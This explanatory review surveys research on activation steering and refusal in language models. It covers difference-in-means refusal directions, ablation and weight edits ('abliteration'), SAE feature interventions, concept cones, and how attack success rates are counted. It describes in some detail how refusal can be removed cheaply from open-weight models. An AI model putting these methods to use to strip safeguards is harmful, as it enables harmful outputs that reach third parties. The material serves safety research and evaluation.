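# Activation steering and language model refusal: how multi-feature interventions compare with targeted ones

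## Refusal, activations and the ways to steer them

Refusal is a language model's trained behaviour of declining requests it treats as harmful. A chat model asked for a phishing email, for example, will usually apologise and offer something else. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, rather than by training or prompting it. It can strengthen or weaken refusal. In 2024, researchers found that removing a single direction from the activations was enough to suppress refusal in many open chat models, and many have since studied whether one direction fully accounts for refusal.

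### How training produces refusal

A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, supplies nearly all of its knowledge. The model learns to refuse later, when developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, and a reward signal based on people's preferences makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes these two methods, together with filters, as the mainstream defence.

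Neither method trains the model to lose knowledge, because a model that has dangerous knowledge and refuses to share it earns the same reward as a model that never had it. We would therefore expect the knowledge to survive, and most of the evidence suggests that it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, relay the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model already has. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) states more directly that training suppresses the unsafe capabilities without erasing them.

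The most telling evidence is how little it takes to undo the training. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, several hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently defeat the existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. That looks more like uncovering something than like teaching it. For contrast, they pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered material on dual-use biology. Those models held out against as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. (They could still use dangerous information when it stood in the prompt, so ignorance has its limits as a defence too.)

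Models also seem to keep encoding whether a request is harmful after they stop reliably refusing harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing models on harmful examples until they overwhelmingly complied, then trained a probe (a simple classifier) for each model to tell harmful requests from benign ones by the model's internal state. In the later layers, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because each model had a newly trained probe, the result doesn't show whether the original safety mechanism survived intact.

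Another weakness of refusal training is that much of its effect falls on the first few tokens of an answer, roughly the opening apology, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found. This may be a fault of the usual training method more than of refusal training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe continuations well into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's own scale, compared with 3.3 under standard preference training.

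Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes safety refusals from "I don't know" refusals, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) studies models instructed to refuse everything. Findings about those behaviours may not apply to safety refusals.

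### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information held at each token. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that, in the notation of Barez and colleagues, the vector after layer ℓ is

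h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with the sum running over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors added by the attention and MLP parts of layer k. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token, and most steering uses activations from the residual stream. In a real model, these vectors have thousands of entries.

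Every later layer reads from the same stream, so a change at one point can affect everything downstream. Because the stream is a sum, anyone with access to it can add or subtract a term. This requires no retraining, so steering takes little compute.

We can picture an activation as a point in space and a concept as a direction in that space. How far the point lies along the direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. For an activation x and a direction r̂ of length one, this distance is the component of x along r̂. It equals the dot product r̂·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

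### Difference in means

The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. Researchers usually estimate it by running the model on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. (The numbers here are invented.) Two harmful prompts give the activations (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8), whose average is (2.3, 1.4). Two harmless prompts give (1, −0.5) and (1.2, 0.1), whose average is (1.1, −0.2). The difference in means is r = (1.2, 1.6). Dividing r by its length, 2, gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Along r̂, the harmful activations have components of 2 and 3, and the harmless ones have components of 0.2 and 0.8.

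Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 128 training prompts of each kind. They computed a set of candidate vectors for each model, then used separate prompts to pick the one that best controlled refusal with little other effect on the model.

The method is simple, but the vector captures any average difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not it relates to refusal. In an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same team conceded that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no name. Later work, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), supports this concern. It found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, with separable effects on behaviour. Some researchers now sort prompts by what the model did instead of what the prompts asked. For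 *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), they subtracted the average activation over prompts the model answered from the average over prompts it refused. The term "refusal direction" can therefore refer to slightly different vectors in different papers.

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

Vector addition changes an activation x to

x′ = x + αv,

where v is the steering vector, here of length one, and α sets the strength. Take the harmless activation (1, −0.5) from the example, let v be r̂ and let α be 2. The result is (1 + 1.2, −0.5 + 1.6) = (2.2, 1.1). Its component along r̂ has gone from 0.2 to 2.2, which is where the harmful prompts lie. If the model's later layers rely on that component to decide whether to decline, the model will now refuse a harmless request. The choice of 2 is not arbitrary. It is the length of r, so the step is exactly the distance between the two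 averages, and Arditi and colleagues likewise add r at its natural length.

Directional ablation removes the component along a direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x).

For the harmful activation (2, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change the component at right angles to r̂.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes only the component that each activation already has along the refusal direction. Addition with a negative α could weaken refusal, but the shift that brings a harmful activation from 2 to 0 would also bring a harmless one from 0.2 to −1.8, a value that the model may never produce by itself. Addition also requires choosing a strength, which ablation does not, and the choice matters a good deal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov,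 Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's answers became nonsensical when it was steered too strongly.

According to Wang and colleagues, addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablation gives evidence that the direction is necessary for it. A targeted intervention acts on one direction chosen because it carries refusal, and a good one passes both tests. Barez and colleagues warn that even then, success does not prove that the direction is the only or the complete representation of refusal. A model may have other representations that nobody has looked for.

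### What a sparse autoencoder does

Difference in means requires that somebody decide in advance what to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries, but nearly all the zᵢ are zero for any one token. Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few features active. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as text in Portuguese or Python code. To identify what a feature stands for, they collect the passages where it is most active and have a person or a language model write a label.

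One way to steer with an SAE feature is to add its direction to the activation, which is ordinary vector addition with v = dᵢ. Another is to switch the feature off. Prakash and colleagues do this by setting the chosen features to zero, rebuilding the activation from the remaining features, and adding back the SAE's original reconstruction error. This is equivalent to subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the original activation for each feature switched off.

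Switching off a feature can remove less of a direction than directional ablation does. Suppose that a feature points exactly along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that the SAE assigns it an activity of 1.2 on the harmful activation (2, 1). Switching it off gives (1.28, 0.04), which still has a component of 0.8 along r̂, whereas ablation would leave none. The remainder comes from other features that overlap with the direction, or from the reconstruction error. Removing refusal this way may therefore require switching off many features even when ablating one direction is enough, so the number of features needed doesn't show that refusal is more complicated.

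Feature labels also deserve some suspicion. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may almost never activate, and that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

### Three meanings of "multi"

Claims that a "multi-feature" or "multi-vector" attack beats a single direction are hard to compare, because researchers combine three quite different things.

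Some multi-direction interventions combine several directions that researchers have each estimated as carrying refusal. Wang and colleagues extend both addition and ablation in this way, and the extension matters more for ablation. Adding several fixed vectors at the same place is the same as adding their sum, so the model still receives a single vector, though one chosen from a wider range. Ablating several directions erases several dimensions. In the two-entry example, removing a second, different direction would leave only (0, 0). A real activation has many more dimensions, but each further direction removed may still take something useful with it.

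Multi-feature interventions change several SAE features at once. Prakash and colleagues look for sets of features that jointly turn a refusal into compliance. The features in such a set don't all have to represent refusal, and many may not.

The third meaning is a pool of many unrelated vectors. Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each broken refusal on the same prompt, then tried the average on other prompts. This method starts from untargeted steering, which means steering along a random direction or one chosen for a purpose other than refusal. However, the vectors are then selected for breaking refusal, and the result is a single vector. Arithmetically, it is closer to a single refusal direction than to a set of SAE features.

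### Who can steer a model

Full steering requires white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has this access. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, and O'Brien and colleagues stress that anyone who has one can modify it at will.

Users of a hosted model can steer it if its interface allows this, though their access is narrower. Korznikov and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through such a public interface. They point out that their pooled vector requires only the ability to steer the model and read its answers, without access to its weights or output probabilities.

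Developers can also steer their own models, and they often want to strengthen refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews several methods that apply refusal steering selectively, so that models refuse harmful requests more firmly but still answer ordinary ones.

Someone who can only type prompts cannot steer a model, because prompts change activations but don't let the user set them directly. If a model's weights are secret and its interface is text-only, ordinary users therefore cannot carry out a steering attack, but steering results are still evidence about how firmly refusal is built in.

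### Steering at run time and editing the weights

Run-time steering lasts only while it is applied, but a weight edit can make the same change permanent. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, and editing the weights can remove the component along r̂ from each contribution c, leaving c − r̂(r̂·c). The sum then has no component along r̂ either. Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to directional ablation throughout the model, so a success rate measured for one holds for the other.

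In practice, the two differ in how people share them. An edited model is a file that people can copy and run with ordinary software, possibly without knowing about the edit. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes the reverse edit, which writes the refusal direction of an original model into the weights of a fine-tuned version that has become too compliant.

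### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge labels the model's answer harmful and compliant. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a keyword rule, and its reliability is a separate problem. Studies often use two prompt sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for scoring the answers, and Arditi and colleagues used the 159 "standard behaviours" in its test portion. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy.

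Studies define this rate differently. Suppose a steered model receives 100 harmful prompts and produces 60 harmful answers, 25 refusals and 15 incoherent answers. The definition above gives a rate of 60 per cent. Prakash and colleagues define it as the share of prompts that don't produce a refusal, which, taken literally, would make it 75 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues explicitly class incoherent answers as safe, while Wang and colleagues count ablation as successful only when the answer is coherent and no longer a refusal. Since heavier interventions tend to produce more incoherent answers, counting those answers as successes can make a combination of many features look more effective than it is.

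Do interventions that combine several directions or features weaken refusal more than removing the single best direction does? Could a model that still refuses after that direction is removed stop refusing under one of the combined interventions?

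## Experiments that remove or add one refusal direction

A combined intervention can only do better than something, and the natural baseline is the targeted intervention that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024.

### The 2024 study

According to their first write-up, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team began by trying to trace the individual neurons and attention heads that produce refusal, but got only the rough outline of a circuit and little insight. They then guessed that many different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature, something like "should refuse", which leads to refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. Earlier researchers had already found evidence for the second prediction by adding a "harmfulness" direction to one model, which raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage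 points. The team called their own version of that result unsurprising, but removing the feature to block refusal was new.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the removal test, the researchers ablated each model's refusal direction while it answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. A keyword rule checked each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked it for harmful content. Refusal fell in every model. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share judged safe from 97 per cent to 15 per cent.

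Those last two figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that it isn't. In the opposite case, an edited Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal and then complied.

For the addition test, the team added the vector while giving the models 100 everyday instructions. The models refused instructions they normally follow. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

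The removal and addition tests are not fully independent. The team discarded every candidate direction that failed to induce refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts, then picked the one that best suppressed refusal, so the chosen direction had already passed a version of the addition test. The first write-up is better evidence that adding a direction induces refusal, because the team chose those directions only for how well removal worked, and adding them still induced refusal. The strength of the effect also varied considerably between models. On the selection prompts, the log-odds that a steered model would open with a refusal averaged 7.7 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.1 for Llama 3 70B, where 0 means even odds.

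Removing the refusal direction did little damage to general ability. The team made the edit permanent in the weights and ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Scores fell by less than one point on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

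TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common falsehoods, is the exception. All 13 edited models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kind that models refuse. That explanation seems plausible, but the drop also means that removing refusal can make a model less accurate on harmless questions.

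### Llama 2 and the system prompt

The success rates by model come from a second experiment, which used HarmBench and the six models that the benchmark's original study included. HarmBench requires each model's default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Someone with white-box access can omit the system prompt, so the team also measured success without it.

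| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On Llama 2 70B, the same edit succeeds 4 per cent or 63 per cent of the time, depending on the system prompt. If a later study reports outperforming the single direction on Llama 2, we therefore need to know the system prompt to tell whether the baseline was weak or strong.

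The models themselves seem to differ in how much safety instructions in the system prompt affect them. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at length to be safe, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. This difference in wording does not seem to fully explain the results, because success fell only slightly when the team gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent for the 7B model and from 84.3 to 78.0 per cent for the 14B model. The team also ran the edited 7B models under 12 system-prompt settings. Success averaged 30.0 per cent for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 per cent for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

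This result fits poorly with a strict reading of the paper's title. The ablated direction stays absent whatever the system prompt contains, so something else must be keeping Llama 2's answers safe. The model may have a second route to refusal, or it may be following the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content. The success rates can't distinguish these explanations because HarmBench's classifier records whether an answer was harmful, not whether it was a refusal.

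### What the two tests prove

A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without affecting refusal. Removing the direction shows that it is necessary for refusal on the prompts tested, and adding it shows that it is sufficient to trigger refusal, at least in a model that is otherwise working normally. Researchers now routinely run both tests. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* applied them to directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B before measuring anything else with those directions.

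More than one direction can pass both tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two components, a and b, is above 2.25. Each component is 2 on harmful prompts, for a sum of 4, and 0.5 on harmless prompts, for a sum of 1. Setting a to zero on a harmful prompt lowers the sum to 2, so the model complies. Raising a by 1.5, the gap between its two averages, on a harmless prompt brings the sum to 2.5, so the model refuses. Making the same changes to b instead gives the same results, so b passes both tests too.

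The direction of a passes both tests. By symmetry, so does the direction of b, which is at right angles to it. The diagonal between them, which difference in means would return, also passes. Passing both tests therefore shows that a direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but not that it is the only one.

With the direction ablated, Llama 3 8B produced only one refusal phrase in 100 answers. We would expect more if the model had a back-up that could produce refusals without that direction. Any other refusal directions in the model therefore probably work together with the ablated one, or come before or after it in the computation. This inference holds only for the kinds of prompt tested. Later researchers have reported "cones" of refusal directions, which is compatible with the 2024 results.

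The tests also don't establish what the direction represents. The edit evidently doesn't just block certain words, since an edited Llama 3 8B still wrote out a standard refusal sentence when asked to. The direction exists before a model learns to refuse. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training and don't refuse. Harmful prompts aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as strongly in the base model. The team concludes that safety training repurposes an existing representation. In a base model, that representation is very unlikely to track a decision to refuse.

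### The affine refinement

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. The average harmless activation usually has a nonzero component along this direction, so zero is usually the wrong target. Ablation then removes part of what harmless prompts have in common, along with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this. A linear function of an activation must be zero when the activation is zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero point can be anywhere, and they put it at the harmless average. If m is that average, the corrected removal is

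x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·m).

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third puts back the amount that a typical harmless prompt has.

In the earlier two-entry example, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the harmless average is m = (1.1, −0.2), so the component of m along r̂ is 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5. Ablating the harmful activation (2, 1) gave (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is 0, lower than that of either harmless prompt (0.2 and 0.8). The corrected version adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), giving (1.1, −0.2), whose component is 0.5. With these numbers the result equals the harmless average, but in general only the component along r̂ will match.

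An error of 0.5 may not matter. But suppose that, in another model, harmless prompts average 10 along the direction and harmful ones average 12. Moving an average harmful prompt to the harmless average takes a shift of 2. Ablation shifts it by 12, to zero, and shifts every harmless prompt by about 10, to a value the model's activations may never otherwise take.

Something like this seems to have happened in one of the ten models that Marshall and colleagues studied, a recurrent network from the RWKV family (an alternative to the transformer). Plain ablation turned its output into strings of digits and fragments, but the corrected version of ablation produced readable text. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

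The correction also makes addition more predictable. Adding a fixed vector shifts a prompt's activations from their original position, so the result still depends on the prompt. Starting every prompt from the same reference point removes much of that dependence. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts then had nearly the same probability of refusal at a given setting. Control was still imperfect, and none of the methods tested worked well on some models. A more thorough technique for erasing a concept didn't improve control and often made it worse.

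It is less clear how much the offset matters for the transformers that most studies use. Arditi and colleagues got coherent answers from 13 of them without it, so the evidence that plain ablation can make a model incoherent comes from a single recurrent network. But the offset adds almost no computation, and a study that compares a multi-direction intervention with ablation that lacks it may underestimate the single direction.

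### Harmfulness and refusal as separate things

In most of the prompts used to estimate a refusal direction, harmfulness and refusal coincide because the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the rest. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two points in the input, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it and prompt the model to start its answer.

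At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model would go on to accept looked like other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens, those requests grouped with the harmless requests that the model accepts, and the harmless requests it was about to refuse grouped with the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

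Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94 per cent for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To show that the directions work differently, the team appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests pushed the answer towards "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

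That is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the assessment is weaker, because "No" is also a way to refuse. The refusal direction might push towards "No" strongly enough to hide a change of assessment. The paper also reports that subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tends to produce "Certainly". This fits its view that the refusal direction affects the form of the reply, since it would be strange if weakening refusal made a model assess a harmless request as harmful.

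If they are right, removing the refusal direction mostly breaks the link between recognising harm and declining, so the model would still represent the request as harmful but help anyway. Consistent with this, an edited Llama 3 8B in the 2024 study was shown a list of requests and asked which it would accept, and it still rejected the same harmful ones as the original, though its reasons no longer made sense. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's internal assessment of harm barely changed after they fine-tuned it to comply with as many as 400 harmful requests. A successful removal therefore gives testers little evidence about whether the model can still recognise harmful requests.

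The two signals may not be cleanly separate. Base models already express the 2024 direction, which suggests that it carries some of both. Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the signals could be interleaved in ways they did not detect.

### The case for the targeted method

Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model with this method costs under $5 of computing. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requires example answers to harmful requests, which take some work to collect, whereas estimating a direction requires only the requests. In their comparison on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning was slightly more effective (8 per cent of answers were judged safe, against 15 per cent for ablation), but it disturbed the model more. On text the model itself had written, prediction error rose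 from 0.195 to 0.273 after fine-tuning, but only to 0.213 after ablation. Subtracting the vector instead of ablating it suppressed refusal about as well but raised the error to 0.441, as we would expect if subtraction pushes activations on harmless prompts well away from their usual values.

Removing or adding a single refusal direction is easy to interpret because the intervention changes one number per activation, the component along that direction. Researchers can also measure this component without changing it. The 2024 study did this with a nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when appended to them. The string lowered the component to roughly the level seen with a harmless prompt, while random strings of the same length did not. The test covered only one string and one model, but it links the refusal direction to a failure caused by text in the prompt rather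 than by edited activations.

Most importantly, researchers can test the method's claim in two ways, since removing the direction should stop refusals and adding it should cause them. A large edit may stop a model from refusing only because it damaged the model. Damage is a poor explanation, however, when adding the same vector makes the model refuse, in fluent sentences, to discuss yoga. An intervention that only suppresses refusal doesn't provide this check.

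### Where it fails

Ablating the ordinary refusal direction removes both mistaken and warranted refusals, so it can't help a developer who only wants the model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) instead estimates a separate vector from harmless prompts that sound harmful, removes the component it shares with the ordinary refusal direction, and ablates the remainder.

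The estimated refusal direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ("abliteration" is a common name for the weight edit), cites a study by Petrov in which harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic yielded no working refusal direction. If that result holds up, the usual method may work partly because its harmful and harmless prompts are about different subjects. Young's own experiments show that results for one model may not apply to its successor. After direction-based removal, newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than older ones. A model could resist removal without having more refusal directions. For example, later layers may partly compensate for the edit, and in some architectures part of an ablated direction re-enters the residual stream.

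Ablating a direction estimated from harmful prompts doesn't remove all refusals unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories and ablated the safety direction. Safety refusals fell sharply, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The researchers infer that these refusals rely on components that the safety direction misses. However, ablating a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusal broadly across categories and models. The choice of prompts used to estimate the direction, rather than the use of a single direction, may therefore explain some of the refusals that remained after the first ablation.

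## Measurements of how many directions carry refusal

A model that still refuses some prompts after ablation may have more refusal directions, or it may have only one that the researchers estimated badly. Success rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so several teams have studied how models represent refusal. They have searched for every direction that controls refusal, measured the angles between directions, and checked whether changing one disturbs another. They found one, five or eleven directions, depending on what they counted.

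### Concept cones

The invented model described earlier refuses whenever a + b is above 2.25, where both components are 2 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones. The directions of a and b pass both the removal test and the addition test, and so does every direction between them. For example, ablating (0.8, 0.6) turns the harmful activation (2, 2) into (−0.24, 0.32), whose sum is 0.08, so the model complies. Adding 1.5 times the same direction to the harmless activation (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.7, 1.4), whose sum is 3.1, so the model refuses. The direction (0.8, −0.6) fails both tests because its entries have opposite signs and their effects on the sum mostly cancel. Ablating it leaves a harmful sum of 3.92, and adding 1.5 times it raises the harmless sum only to 1.3.

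A region like the one between a and b is a concept cone. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define one as the set of directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where every r in the set controls refusal. The basis directions b₁ to b_N have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and N is the cone's dimension. The ban on negative weights keeps out directions like (0.8, −0.6).

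Here, a direction controls refusal if it passes the usual two tests and meets two more conditions. Adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it must not change how the model responds to harmless prompts. The team searched for such directions with an optimiser instead of averaging activations. A single direction found this way suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction. On Llama 3 8B, for example, ablating them gave attack success rates of 80.3 and 79.7 per cent respectively. The optimised direction also lowered the model's TruthfulQA score less, from 52.8 to 51.0, compared with 48.7 for difference in means.

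The team then searched for whole cones in seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it, ablated each one separately, and measured the resulting attack success rate. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model.

As the dimension of the cones rose, more of the sampled directions had low success rates, and the weakest became much weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was marked at five dimensions. Within the Qwen family, success rates fell faster in smaller models, perhaps because their activations have fewer entries (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 5,120 in the 14-billion one) and so less room for separate directions. Inducing refusal was easier, and nearly all directions still did so even in the larger cones. Five dimensions is therefore a soft limit, which depends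 on how many weak directions one will accept.

The invented model illustrates one possible reason for the decline. If refusal depends on the sum of N equal components instead of two, ablating one basis direction removes 1/N of the sum, which is half in two dimensions but a fifth in five. The basis directions form the edges of the cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues observe that the edges tend to fail first. A model that bases refusal on a single number could thus contain a cone of several dimensions, whose size would depend partly on how much of the refusal signal the model can lose before it complies.

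In another experiment, the team sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they ablated a single direction, generated the same number of answers with some randomness, and again kept the best. The cone did better when there were few samples, which suggests that different directions work on different prompts, but this advantage disappeared with many samples.

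### Right angles and independence

It is tempting to treat two directions at right angles as two separate mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles and have length one, then ablating v from an activation x leaves the component along r alone:

r̂·(x − v̂(v̂·x)) = r̂·x.

This equation holds only at the point of the ablation. The later layers compute their contributions from the altered activation, and these contributions may contain more or less of r than before.

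Wollschläger and colleagues checked whether this happens. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in each layer's activations on 128 harmful prompts. In later layers, ablating either direction weakened the other, so the two were not independent under ablation even though they were at right angles.

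They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged in every layer considered. They searched for refusal directions that met this standard as closely as possible and found several. Each was independent of the difference in means and of all those found before it. Each also suppressed refusal far better than a random direction, but less successfully than the one found before it. The model may have a limited supply of independent directions, or the search may become harder as constraints are added.

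The team concludes that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. In support, they report that ablating more of the independent directions together suppressed more refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They also optimised text suffixes for harmful prompts to make the model comply while weakening the first direction. These suffixes worked 36 per cent of the time, about as often as ablating that direction, so input text alone can weaken at least one of the directions.

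"Independent mechanisms" may still be too strong a description. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other is present, but the model may still use both to make a single decision. In the invented model, setting a to zero leaves b at 2, yet the model bases one decision on their sum. The search was also biased, as the team acknowledges, because it optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which came from a model steered with the difference in means. Directions found this way could be several inputs to one process.

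### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues estimated a separate difference in means for each of their 11 kinds of refusal, which include refusals of requests for hate speech, help with crime or unqualified professional advice, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech nearly coincided, at 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles to the one for general safety refusals, at 0.13. These differences are too large to be sampling noise, because when the team re-estimated a direction from new prompts of the same kind, its similarity to the original averaged at least 0.97. The directions formed two broad clusters, one for content that policy forbids and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

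The 11 directions are therefore distinct, though not necessarily as ways of refusing, since each also captures the topic of its prompts.

Adding each direction had a similar effect. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the strengths used in their main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. They describe the directions as sharing a single control knob.

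Results that close to 100 per cent are weak evidence that the directions are alike, because any direction strong enough to make a model refuse everything will give the same result. Weaker settings are more informative. In Gemma, the directions for crime, hate speech, mistaken refusals and treating the model as a person could each be set so that the model refused 65 or 66 per cent of harmless prompts. At those settings, it refused between 95 and 100 per cent of harmful prompts, so the trade-off was nearly the same for all four. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the model refusing about half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, the same as without steering.

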